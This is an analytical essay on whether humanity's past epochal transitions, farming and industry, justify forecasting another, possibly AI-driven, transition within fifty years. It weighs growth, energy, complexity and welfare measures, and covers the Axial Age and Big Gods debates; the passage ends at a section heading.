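# Epochal change in the last million years of human history, and whether it justifies forecasting another transition

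## What is the argument from past transitions?

The argument from past transitions is an attempt to forecast the long-run future of the world economy from its history. Two or three changes in the human past, called epochal transitions, altered how most people lived and how fast the whole human economy grew. The most important were the move from hunting and gathering to farming and, much later, the Industrial Revolution. Proponents argue that since such transitions have happened before, another may happen, perhaps within about fifty years. Most writers who expect one that soon think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it.

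Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that most innovations happen within an era of growth and don't change its basic growth rate, but a few very rare ones "suddenly change everything". One of these led to farming and another to industry, so he concluded that we must admit another could come.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

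1. Few events stand out. Of all the large changes in the human past, only two or three altered both the way most people lived and the growth rate of the whole economy.
2. These events share a pattern. Each time, a faster-growing way of making a living began small inside the old economy, spread until it made up most of the whole, and pulled the overall growth rate up with it.
3. The pattern can recur.
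4. Something in the next fifty years could make it recur.
5. So a change of the same scale within fifty years deserves a serious probability, high enough to matter for planning.

Fire, writing and computers changed people's lives, but Hanson argues that each arrived within an era of growth and left that era's basic growth rate unchanged. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) concludes that only a handful of thousands of large changes were fundamental, which is a lot to conclude from growth figures. It holds that the rest either mattered little or would have come anyway, at about the same time and size.

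For the pattern to recur, there must be a reason why faster growth was impossible earlier but could become possible later. The simplest reason Hanson offers is that some ways of growing may work only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. If more such thresholds exist, an economy that keeps growing will cross them. He grants that none may remain, because the economy could be nearing fundamental limits.

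History cannot establish the fourth premise, which requires naming a technology or some other cause and arguing from present-day evidence that it could arrive in time. Even a reader who accepts all four premises need not accept the conclusion, because the premises show only that another transition could happen. Assigning it a serious probability also requires an estimate of the rate of transitions.

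### Possible, likely, and likely soon

Writers on the subject often conflate three conclusions: that another transition is possible, that it is likely at some time, and that it is likely within fifty years. A single past transition is nearly enough to show that another is possible. The second conclusion also requires assuming that civilisation will last and that growth has not reached a limit. A forecast for the next fifty years requires either an estimate of how often transitions occur or a specific cause that can already be identified.

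A further transition could be likely in the long run and still be unlikely within the lifetime of anyone now alive. Two transitions in about 10,000 years is an average of one per 5,000 years. If the chance were the same every year, the probability of another would be about 63% within the next 5,000 years and about 1% within the next fifty. A forecaster could justify a fifty-year probability well above 1% by counting opportunities in something other than calendar years, such as human births or doublings of output, which are both concentrated in recent centuries. The alternative is to argue that a sufficient cause is close.

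### A scale of dates

Most of the dates and populations for the last 50,000 years before industry come from Bruni (2017), *Some notes on population history, the demographic transition and the demographic future*. Hanson takes the oldest population figure from genetic and anthropological work. Bruni warns that the prehistoric numbers are not based on primary statistics and may be badly wrong.

| Date | What was happening | People alive (rough estimate) |
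|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 500,000 BC | Early humans live by hunting and gathering | 500,000 |
| 50,000 to 30,000 BC | Specialised tools, fishing gear and art appear | |
| 13,000 to 12,000 BC | People reach the Americas | |
| 10,000 BC | The shift to farming begins | 6 million |
| 8500 BC | Many Middle Eastern sites show farming; China follows a little later | |
| 3500 to 2500 BC | Farming appears in Central and South America, then in what is now the United States | |
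| AD 1750 | Industrialisation is beginning in Britain | 770 million |
| 1965 | About a quarter of the world's people live in developed economies | 3.3 billion |
| 2026 | The present | over 8 billion |

Farming takes up a little over 1% of the million years, and industry about 0.03%.

### How economists measure growth over such a span

Gross world product is the value of everything people produce in a year. Hanson put it at about $50 trillion in 2008. For nearly all the period in the table, nobody recorded prices or output, so economists infer the figure from population. The economic historian Brad DeLong did this in 1998, using the observation that income per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson, who built on DeLong's series, expresses the result in units of one person living at subsistence. On this measure, six million people living at subsistence in 10,000 BC produced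 six million units, and would have produced twelve million if they had been twice as well off.

This shortcut works only in a Malthusian economy, where extra output soon turns into extra people. Suppose a valley feeds 1,000 people at subsistence and a better crop raises its harvest by 20%. For a while each person eats 20% more. Then more children survive, the population climbs to 1,200, and everyone is back at subsistence. The improvement can then be detected from the size of the population but not from wages.

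The same fact weakens the case for the supposed common pattern. *Explaining the industrial transition* (2008), an article on long-run economic history, describes three steady states and two transitions between them. Both transitions enlarged the economy, but they affected the standard of living differently, and the industrial one brought more than two centuries of sustained growth in income per person. Galor (2010), in *Unified Growth Theory and Comparative Development*, puts the rise at tenfold over two centuries, after millennia of stagnation. The transitions to farming and industry look much more alike in total output than in living standards, so the argument depends on total output being the right measure.

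A quantity that grows exponentially grows at a constant percentage rate, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. For small rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate, so a quantity growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. On Bruni's figures, population rose from 6 million to 770 million between 10,000 BC and 1750. That is seven doublings in 11,750 years, or one about every 1,700 years, at an average growth rate of 0.04% a year. Hanson gives a doubling time of about 900 years for the farming era, partly because he starts some 7,000 years ago, when farming had already spread. The choice of starting date can change a doubling time by a factor of two.

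When an economy grows exponentially at a steady rate, each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth combined. Going from 8 to 16 adds 8, while going from 1 to 8 adds only 7. *Power to the People* (Kander 2014) correctly observes that the short modern era has seen more economic growth than all of previous history, but this is poor evidence of a transition, which would show up as a shorter doubling time.

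With hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to size, so that

dY/dt = aY²

where Y is output, t is time and a is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If output needs 1,000 years to go from 1 to 2, it needs 500 to reach 4, 250 to reach 8, and so on. These intervals add up to 2,000 years, at which date the equation gives infinite output. No real economy can follow such a curve to the end. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population in 1960 and reached infinity on 13 November 2026, and their paper soon became, as Hanson recalls, an infamous warning against taking a model too literally. The difference between the two kinds of growth matters because a smooth hyperbolic curve contains no separate transitions to count.

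### Where the idea comes from

The Italian economic historian Carlo Cipolla gave an early version of the argument, with two events. His book *The economic history of world population* (1970, first published in 1962) opens with a chapter on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, called "The two revolutions", and closes with one called "An age of transition". Cipolla used this scheme to organise the past, and Hanson later cited it as an example of history told as a sequence of modes of growth.

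The economist Simon Kuznets offered more careful terms in his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth* (1971). He defined an "epochal innovation" as a major breakthrough in knowledge that becomes a dominant source of growth over a long period and spreads to a substantial part of the world. An "economic epoch" is the period defined by such an innovation. He treated growth since the late eighteenth century as one epoch, with modern science as its likely source, and left open whether anyone could identify and date the others. He warned that dividing history into epochs is "a complicated intellectual choice", since modern growth also continued many older trends.

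The size of a jump in growth depends heavily on the baseline, as Kuznets's figures show. In the developed countries total product had grown at about 3% a year, enough to multiply it more than fifteenfold in a century. Product per person had grown about ten times as fast as in Western Europe before the mid-nineteenth century, and population four or five times as fast as in earlier centuries. Kuznets concluded that growth in total product had accelerated forty to fifty times, apparently by multiplying these two figures together. But the growth rate of total product is roughly the sum of the rates for population and product per person, so his figures imply an earlier rate of roughly 0.4% a year and an acceleration of about seven times. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the sixtyfold jump Hanson reports for the world as a whole.

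He also asked whether expansion into space might be the precursor of a further epoch, though he did not predict that it would be. Plausible candidates like this are easy to name, but in the fifty-five years since, a little more than the window now under discussion, space travel has not changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson fitted a separate exponential growth mode to each of hunting, farming and industry, and used the sequence to forecast whether another transition might follow. He credits Jesse Ausubel and Perrin Meyer with having already speculated, in 1994, about an "information" pulse that would raise population by another order of magnitude. Hanson concluded that a very dramatic change within the next century is likely if one takes the sequence of modes seriously and the next transition resembles the earlier ones.

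Holden Karnofsky drew much less from the same history. He was choosing causes for a large philanthropic funder, and needed a name for the sort of AI that would matter most. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the turn to farming or the turn to industry. He added a more detailed test, which an AI system could meet in any of three ways:

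- it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- it could do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or over half of world wages;
- it could itself be the main driver, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky thought it a mistake to dismiss another epochal event as unprecedented or impossible, since two had occurred in the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. This is the first and weakest of the three conclusions. He also put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but he based that estimate mainly on long discussions of recent AI research with a few technical advisers, not on the historical argument.

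His definition was also easy to misread. Open Philanthropy, the funder in question, later explained that people confused it with talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. The funder meant a change at least as large as the one that followed the original Industrial Revolution, which exceeded that of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars on six measures of human empowerment and well-being. It called its view that AI had a reasonable chance of causing such a change within decades "very contentious". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that "comparable to the industrial revolution" is still an unclear standard, and propose separate levels of transformation instead. The objection seems right, and it matters for forecasting because two people can agree on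 a probability while expecting very different things.

Jason Crawford, who studies the history of technology and founded the Roots of Progress Institute, makes a recent version of the argument in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025). He divides human history into the stone, agricultural and industrial ages and asks whether there could be a fourth. World output grew by less than a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, by a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and by single-digit percentages in the industrial age. If the progression continued, a fourth age would eventually bring sustained double-digit growth. At 10% a year, output doubles in about seven years. Crawford names AI as the best candidate to start a fourth age, though he expects it to take decades to transform most sectors of the economy.

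There are two transitions between the three ages. Hanson has also used a longer list. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* gives the three most disruptive transitions as the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which makes three precedents instead of two.

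## Which events of the last million years stand out?

Whether history offers one precedent, two or a dozen depends on what an event must change in order to count. Writers on the subject use four measures, often without separating them:

- growth: total output or population starts to grow faster and keeps doing so;
- energy: each person uses more food, fuel and raw material;
- social complexity: people live in larger settlements and states, with more layers of authority and better ways of storing information;
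- welfare and power: people live longer or better, or become able to do more.

The most common candidates are the control of fire, language, farming, cities with writing, the Scientific Revolution and industry. Some people would add religions and ideologies, which are harder to assess on any of these measures.

### Fire and language

Archaeologists have found traces of burning about a million years old in Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, but hearths become common only from about 400,000 years ago. The use of fire therefore spread over hundreds of thousands of years, and population estimates are too coarse to show whether fire changed the growth rate.

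Energy use puts a rough upper bound on the effect of fire. In *Social Development* (2010), the historian Ian Morris estimated "energy capture", meaning all the food, fuel and raw materials a person uses in a day, for the most developed societies of East and West since 14,000 BC. He put late Ice Age hunter-gatherers at about 4,000 kilocalories. An adult needs 2,000 to 2,700 of those as food, which leaves at most about 2,000 for everything people burned, wore or built with. Fire can hardly have more than doubled energy use, even over a very long time. It may have mattered more by making other changes possible. David Christian, in *Contingency, Pattern and the S-curve in Human History*, notes that people could settle ice-age Siberia only once they could control fire, sew close-fitting clothes and hunt mammoth.

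Language leaves no remains, so archaeologists infer it from behaviour that seems to require it, such as art, ornaments, complex tools and long-distance exchange. Together, these behaviours are called behavioural modernity. On an older view, they appeared suddenly some 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, which would make their appearance a good candidate for a transition. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). In the African record they found blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance exchange tens of thousands of years earlier, at different sites and times. They argued that people developed these behaviours gradually in Africa and later carried them to Europe, where their arrival looks sudden.

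Part of this dispute is about timescale, which affects how many bursts of change a person counts. According to *Game-Changing Innovations*, an article on models of cultural change, the record of stone tools can look stepwise, with long calm periods between bursts such as the turn to farming, yet each calm period contains smaller bursts. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* raises the possibility that some novelties look sudden only because of the scale at which they are viewed, and are in fact the sum of many small changes over a long time.

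The estimated population rose from half a million in 500,000 BC to 6 million in 10,000 BC, which is between three and four doublings in 490,000 years, but nobody can tell from these estimates whether or when growth sped up during that period. Christian instead looks for evidence of early innovation in how far humans spread. People reached Australia perhaps 50,000 years ago and the Americas by 13,000 years ago, and each new habitat required new skills. Language may well have mattered more than anything that came after it. But there is much less growth data for the arrival of humans, which Hanson sometimes counts as a third precedent, than for farming or industry.

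### Farming

Farming passes the growth test easily. On the same estimates, population doubled about once every 140,000 years before farming and once every 1,700 years after it, an eightyfold acceleration. The early figures are guesses, but even if the population of 500,000 BC was only a fifth of the estimate, the acceleration would still be about fiftyfold. Christian explains that simple farming could support perhaps fifty times as many people as most kinds of foraging, and that farmers had reasons to raise more children because they didn't have to carry them from camp to camp, could wean them early on cooked grain, and could put them to work.

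Energy use per person rose far more slowly. Morris's Western "core", the most developed part of the West at each date, lay in the triangle between modern Iraq, Egypt and Greece during this period. He estimates that people there used 5,000 kilocalories a day in 10,000 BC and 8,000 in 5000 BC, which is growth of about 0.01% a year.

Farming may have lowered human welfare. Gregory Clark, excerpted in *Text for class 3* (2022), says that average welfare, if anything, declined from the Stone Age to 1800, and that the unskilled poor of 1800 would have lived better in a band of hunter-gatherers. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, also guesses that the quality of life fell noticeably with farming, as more people came to live under hierarchy and slavery. He says he could easily change his mind, for example if he came to trust the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy.

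In *The false calm before steam*, DeLong quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias's point that technology can advance in a Malthusian economy even while incomes stay flat. So a list based on growth must include farming, while one based on welfare must leave it out or count it as a setback.

### Cities, writing and science

Cities, states and writing are the obvious candidates on the third measure. The best data come from Seshat, a databank in which researchers record past societies' traits, such as population, levels of administration and writing. Turchin and Gavrilets (2021) reviewed analyses of these data in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* and found periods of apparent stasis interspersed with rapid change. They attribute large-scale change mainly to interactions between polities, through competition and war but also exchange and selective imitation.

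This supports the idea that history moves in bursts, but it does little to show that there were two of them. If rivalry between neighbouring states drives complexity, the bursts should come at different dates in different regions, and the measure will yield many regional transitions. Much of the evidence also comes from one databank, Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and data-based history, lists sixteen works on the evolution of social complexity. Eight are quantitative, and six of those use Seshat. The databank mostly covers societies before industry, so it cannot show how the Industrial Revolution ranks against the other transitions.

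The first states also stand out more than the first farms in Morris's energy figures. Daily use in the Western core doubled from 10,000 kilocalories in 4000 BC to 20,500 in 1500 BC, growing about three times as fast as in the early farming millennia. The difference deserves some caution, because Morris first fixed his estimates for the Ice Age and classical antiquity and then filled in the gap. Cities brought no clear break in population growth. Christian puts them in the same "agrarian regime" as the first villages, a long period in which population repeatedly outran food supply and then collapsed.

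The outcome measures rose only slowly during the Scientific Revolution. Christian cites the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates that world output per person rose from $565 in 1500 to $667 in 1820 (in 1990 dollars), or about 0.05% a year. Energy use in the Western core rose from 27,000 kilocalories in 1500 to 32,000 in 1700, faster than in antiquity but still less than 0.1% a year.

Yet science may have caused the much larger changes that followed, as Kuznets believed. Historians who date transitions by measured outcomes will always miss a cause that takes two centuries to have its effect. Crawford (2022) argues that accounts of the Industrial Revolution focus too narrowly on steam and coal, and that it was part of wider and longer trends than the usual definition covers. On that view, the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions could be parts of a single event, and whether to count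 one or two depends on how broadly the historian defines the event.

### Industry

Industrialization stands out on every measure with long-run data. In the Western core, energy use per person rose from 38,000 kilocalories a day in 1800 to 92,000 in 1900 and 230,000 in 2000, a sixfold increase in 200 years. The previous sixfold increase took 10,000 years, from 10,000 BC to the time of Christ, and the figure barely changed over the next seventeen centuries.

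Morris admits that his method for estimating these numbers calls for "constant guesswork", and reliable Western statistics begin only in the early nineteenth century. His core region also moves, so the figure for 1800 describes north-western Europe and the one for 2000 describes the United States. The rise for the whole world must have been smaller. Coal accounts for only part of the rise in Morris's figures. Of the 54,000 kilocalories he adds between 1800 and 1900, about 34,000 came from fossil fuels and 18,000 from wood and other plant and animal material.

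The widest comparison is by Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal project that grew out of his work for Open Philanthropy. He looked for measures of human well-being and empowerment with usable estimates back to 1000 BC, and settled on six:

- life expectancy at birth;
- gross domestic product per person;
- the share of people in extreme poverty;
- energy capture, from Morris;
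- war-making capacity, also from Morris, as a stand-in for technological power;
- the share of people living in a democracy.

All six bend sharply upwards soon after 1800. Before then, average life expectancy may have risen or fallen by about five years; by 2000 it was some 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Income per person, on DeLong's series, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Maddison's series rises less than ninefold since 1820, while DeLong's rises more than thirtyfold since 1800, largely because DeLong adds an allowance for the value of new goods. In both series, the increase is far larger than any earlier fluctuation.

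Open Philanthropy took its comparison with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the world wars from this work. None of those events permanently changed the trend in any of the six lines. The Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people between 1345 and 1353, by Muehlhauser's estimate. The First World War killed 0.8%, the 1918 influenza pandemic 3.3% and the Second World War 2.9%. None of these disasters had a lasting effect even on world population.

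Steady exponential growth would also look flat and then vertical on an ordinary scale, but on a logarithmic scale it would be a straight line. In his companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser reports that the jump still appears on a logarithmic scale, which is stronger evidence that the growth rate itself changed.

For three of the six measures, the flat part of the chart is an assumption. Muehlhauser had no data series for life expectancy or poverty before modern times, so he drew slowly rising lines to represent what historians seem to believe. His source on democracy begins in 1800, and he set every earlier year to zero. He thinks better data would give the same picture, and that seems likely.

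The choice of measures also matters. Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness, social life or slavery, and he suspects that a chart of slavery might not have followed the same pattern as the other charts until about 1900. CarwilBJ, in *CarwilBJ's Twitter Archive*, objects that energy capture and war-making capacity are essentially the Industrial Revolution's own metrics. That objection is fair for those two measures, but it doesn't apply to life expectancy, which has more than doubled and which almost anyone would include.

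A larger gap is that the chart starts in 1000 BC, so it covers 0.3% of the last million years. Muehlhauser calls farming perhaps the best contender for a change comparable in size to industry, but mostly leaves it aside for lack of data. He makes a strong case that industry has no rival in recorded history, but his work doesn't support the claim that there were two such events.

### Short lists and long ones

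Other writers start from a list of events and look for a pattern in the dates. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, credits the French writer François Meyer with perhaps the first attempt, in 1947. Meyer chose four upswings in human development: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The intervals between them shrink from about 3,950 years to 1,650 and then 650, each time to roughly two-fifths of the previous length. Continuing the series would have put a fifth upswing at about 2010.

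Only one of Meyer's dates, 1750, matches a transition on the usual short list. Farming began more than 5,000 years before his first date. Roodman describes Meyer's explanation, which appealed to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as pseudoscientific. Roodman's own work also gives the short list little support. When he plots world output on logarithmic scales for both size and time, farming and industry appear only as "gentle undulations" about a line. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) also finds that the industrial revolution was almost on trend, though it calls its analysis very crude.

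*Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates* (LePoire, 2019) lists six transitions. Early farming began about 15,000 years ago, early civilisation 5,000, markets 1,500, capitalism 500, industry 150 and the search for sustainability 50. Each phase lasts about a third as long as the one before. The last transition is doubtful because the move to sustainable energy is at best unfinished.

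The forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by size on his Technological Richter Scale, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Each step up means ten times the magnitude and about a tenth of the frequency. An 8 is a candidate for technology of the century, such as electricity, the car or the internet. The 9s include fire, the wheel, farming, the printing press and nuclear weapons. A 10 defines a new epoch for the planet. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* gives a 10 to only one past event, the rise of *Homo sapiens* to dominance, and ranks farming and industry lower.

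Taken literally, the rule of one 8 a century implies one 9 every thousand years and one 10 every ten thousand. Over the last 12,000 years that gives about twelve 9s, close to Silver's remark that they can be counted on one or two hands. Over a million years it gives a thousand 9s, which nobody believes, so the rate cannot have been constant. The scale also has no procedure for assigning scores. Silver puts the blockchain in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz thinks this is plainly wrong, and his readers agreed when he polled them.

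The longest lists are those of Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil. In 2002 Modis, a physicist and forecaster, combined lists from many sources into 28 milestones that run from the Big Bang to the internet. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of key events on logarithmic scales, with the time before the present on one axis and the gap to the next event on the other. The points fell near a straight line, which he took as evidence that change was accelerating and would continue to accelerate. Modis used much the same material but, as LePoire notes, found a logistic trend, an S-shaped curve on which change eventually slows down.

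Such lists crowd towards the present at least partly because recent events left better records. People remember the telephone, the radio and the television as three inventions, and may enter half a million years of improvements to stone tools as one. A simple calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that one important event happens every fifty years throughout history, with no acceleration at all, and that its chance of reaching a modern list is 50/t, where t is the number of years since it happened. An event from fifty years ago is sure of a place, and one from 5,000 years ago has a 1% chance. The expected number of listed events between t₁ and t₂ years ago is

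∫ (1/50) × (50/t) dt = ln(t₂/t₁)

which is about 1.1 whenever t₂ is three times t₁. The list will hold roughly one event from between 50 and 150 years ago, and also roughly one from between 5,000 and 15,000 years ago, although 200 happened in that longer period. This reproduces LePoire's spacing from a history that never sped up.

The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events on his list arbitrarily. Kurzweil replied that fifteen separate lists gave the same line, but people who compile lists from the same surviving records will tend to omit the same events. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that a chart which counts years back from the present would have pointed to "now" in whatever year someone drew it. This objection also applies to Modis's milestones, whichever curve he fits to them.

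Karnofsky's *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)* defends the crowding of important events towards the present. His table of events gives one column to all of prehistory, three to the first 6,000 years of civilisation, two to the next 300 years and six to the last 200. He thinks this is right and not recency bias, because population, economic growth and child mortality show the same pattern. He concedes that his sources are probably biased, and that he found timelines of technology much more easily than timelines of slavery or women's rights.

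Karnofsky is probably right that change has accelerated, but the evidence for this comes from population and output figures, and the lists of events add very little. A compiler who already knows how history turned out can also choose events to fit a pattern, which makes the list weaker as statistical evidence.

### What each measure admits

The familiar pair of transitions, farming and industry, stands out only when we measure growth in total output or population. If we measure energy or welfare, only industry stands out. If we measure social complexity, we find scattered regional changes, most of them after farming began and before steam power.

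| Candidate | Growth of output or population | Energy per person | Social complexity | Welfare and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Data too coarse | At most a doubling, very slowly | Unknown | More power; welfare unknown |
| Language and behavioural modernity | Data too coarse | No clear change | Probably a large change, perhaps gradual | More power; welfare unknown |
| Farming | About eighty times faster | Slow rise | Larger, settled communities | More power; welfare probably fell |
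| Cities and writing | No clear break | Somewhat faster rise, partly interpolated | Large changes, in regional bursts | More power for states; little gain for most people |
| Scientific Revolution | No break at the time | Small rise | No clear break | No break at the time |
| Industry | Much faster | Sixfold in 200 years in the Western core | Beyond most of the Seshat data | Very large gains |
| Events admitted | Two: farming and industry | One: industry | Several, at different dates in different regions | One clear gain: industry |

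## Do religious and ideological movements belong on the list?

More than half of the world's people were Christian or Muslim in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. Their religions influence whom they marry, what they eat, how they bury their dead and, in many countries, who inherits their property. A list of events that changed almost everything looks odd if it includes the steam engine but not the founding of Christianity or Islam.

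There are similar arguments for including the Reformation, the Enlightenment and communism. The Reformation split Western Christianity and led to more than a century of religious conflict, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a fifth of the people in the German lands. Enlightenment writers supplied much of the argument for written constitutions, religious toleration and the abolition of slavery. At their height, communist parties governed about a third of humanity and abolished most private ownership of land and factories. They also spent forty years fighting or preparing to fight the capitalist countries. In China, communism affected peasants born in 1930 long before industry did.

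Yet none of these movements shows up as a lasting change in the growth rate of the world economy. Christianity and Islam both began and spread widely in the first millennium AD. Maddison estimates that world population rose from about 230 million to 270 million over those thousand years, or 0.02% a year, about half the average rate for the farming era. These rough estimates show no acceleration as the new religions spread. They don't show that religion slowed growth either, since the same centuries brought plagues and the fall of the Roman and Han empires. The Reformation began in 1517, early in the three centuries of very slow growth in world output per person that preceded industry. It also started in Western Europe, which held only about an eighth of the world's people.

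A more recent test is the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union between 1989 and 1991. World output grew at roughly 3% a year in both the 1980s and the 1990s. Ideology can matter far more within a single country. The Bank of Korea estimates that income per person in South Korea is more than twenty times that in the North. A government can evidently keep its people out of the industrial growth mode, but no communist government created a faster mode.

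Measuring welfare instead of output only slightly strengthens the case for listing these movements. Karnofsky's welfare-based table of history leaves out most rulers, wars and empires. He finds that the Roman Empire barely registers in measures of quality of life, and that nothing in ancient Greece made ordinary people healthier, richer or safer. He includes changes of belief that altered many lives, but as individual reforms, such as the Ottoman reforms of the mid-nineteenth century, which abolished the slave trade and declared all religions politically equal.

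### The Axial Age

Karnofsky's low opinion of ancient Greece conflicts with the best-known claim that a change of belief transformed history. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers made this claim in *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949). He argued that between 800 and 200 BC, people in China, India, Iran, Palestine and Greece began to question inherited myths and to judge human conduct by universal standards. This was the time of Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and Plato. Jaspers found the coincidence striking because he thought the five regions had little contact with one another. He called the period the Axial Age because he believed it had shaped everything since.

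Later scholars disagree about what the change consisted of. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt emphasised that rulers became answerable to a higher law, while Robert Bellah emphasised "second-order thinking", the habit of critically examining one's own beliefs and institutions. Others point to the idea of a reality beyond the everyday world, conceived as a God in the West and often as impersonal forces such as the Tao in the East. Abrutyn (2021), in *Reconceptualizing the Axial Age as the Re-Emergence of Transcendence*, notes that how new this idea was remains an open question. Scholars also disagree widely about the dates. Some start the period as early as the fourteenth century BC to include the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, and others extend it into the seventh century AD to include Muhammad.

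Mullins, Hoyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Assessment of “Axial Age” Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence*, tested the claim with Seshat, the historical databank. They chose twelve traits that writers on the Axial Age regard as typical of it. Some concern belief:

- religious teachings include moral rules;
- gods or their agents punish wrongdoing;
- gods know everything and care how people behave;
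- rulers are not gods.

Others concern institutions, such as a formal legal code, full-time officials, limits on the ruler's power and a way to remove him. For every century from long before 800 BC until long after 200 BC, they coded each trait as present or absent in ten regions. Five were Jaspers's own, and the other five were Egypt, Turkey, Italy, Cambodia and Japan, which most accounts leave out. Including them matters because a scholar who looks only at the places where a change supposedly happened can't tell whether it also happened elsewhere.

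The traits appeared across Africa, Europe and Asia hundreds and sometimes thousands of years before the supposed Axial Age. In Israel-Palestine, ten of the twelve were present before 800 BC, when Egypt and other powers ruled parts of the region. Egypt had many of them too, and by the mid-second millennium BC the Hittite kings in Turkey may have ruled without claiming to be gods. The traits did not arrive together, and they did not always last. Japan adopted Buddhism by the sixth century AD but went on treating its rulers as divine. In Italy, Christianity brought gods and rules more concerned with morality, but government also became more autocratic in the same period.

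Mullins and colleagues did find some support for Jaspers. Legal and administrative reforms became more common in the late first millennium BC, and the new religions and philosophies made stronger claims about equality than most earlier ones, though they rarely extended them to women. The coding is also crude. It marks morality as "present" both in a society with one moral rule and in a society obsessed with morality, so it could miss a large increase in emphasis. It can't measure second-order thinking at all, which Bellah considered central. The study is good evidence against a single, simultaneous turning point, but much weaker evidence against the view that these religions and philosophies mattered enormously.

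Some scholars have responded by changing the label. The sociologist John Torpey proposes three axial ages: a moral one in the first millennium BC, a material one from about 1750 and a mental one happening now. Eugene Halton would replace the term with "moral revolution". Schewel, reviewing both proposals in the journal *Existenz*, recommends keeping "axial age" as a loose label, like "antiquity" or "medieval". That seems sensible for historians, but a forecaster can't count a period that has no agreed beginning or end.

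### Did moralizing gods build large societies?

A religious change could still belong on the list if it made large states possible. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and others have argued for something like this in the Big Gods hypothesis. They propose that people who believe a god watches them and punishes cheating will cooperate with strangers, so societies with such gods can grow larger than their rivals.

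Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) tested this with Seshat data in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, published in *Nature*. They reported the opposite order, with moralizing gods tending to appear only after a society had passed about a million people. They concluded that such gods might help hold an empire together but were not needed to build one.

The result depended on how Whitehouse and colleagues treated gaps in the record. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 490 of the 801 observations of belief, or 61%, were unknown. Whitehouse and colleagues had entered all of these as "no moralizing gods" without saying so in their paper. Most of the gaps came from smaller societies, many of which had no writing. In Hawaii, for example, moralizing gods first appear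 in the data when Europeans arrive to write about them, although other evidence suggests that Hawaiians already believed in spirits that punished wrongdoing. Only one of the twelve regions in the main test had a known absence of moralizing gods before their first known presence.

When Beheim and colleagues used only the known observations, or filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, the finding reversed. Their models suggested that moralizing gods emerged about 600 to 1,400 years before the first record of them. Moving the first appearance back by just one century reversed the original before-and-after comparison. Conquest made the comparison especially sensitive to dating, because when an empire took over a region, the region was recorded as having the empire's population as well as its gods. The population of the Deccan in India therefore appeared to grow from thousands to around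 twenty million within a century.

Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in July 2021. The researchers' own reanalysis had weakened their conclusions, according to Retraction Watch (2021). But in June 2022 Whitehouse, François and colleagues published a corrected and expanded study, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, which again found that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralizing gods. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) replied to commentators in *Big Gods and big science*, arguing that productive farming and intense warfare had caused both large states and moralizing religion, which would explain why the two so often occur together.

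The dispute continues. Some critics used a simulation to argue that the new method can't establish what caused what, and Turchin and colleagues replied that the simulation made false assumptions about how the data arose. They also pointed to 219 pages of tables that justify their codings, including the cases where they inferred that a belief was absent. This is much better than treating every gap in the evidence as the absence of a belief, but it is still very hard to show that people who left no writing did not hold one. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023), a study of fifteen cultures, accepts that belief in moral punishment tends to go with larger societies, but warns that databases of this kind have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples.

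Neither side's account gives the forecaster an additional transition to count. On Turchin and colleagues' account, moralizing religion was largely a consequence of farming and the wars between farming states; on their critics', it emerged gradually, at dates nobody can fix. The missing-data problem is less serious for the Axial Age study by Mullins and colleagues, because treating gaps as absences makes traits look later than they were, and they found the traits earlier than expected.

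### Ideas as causes of growth

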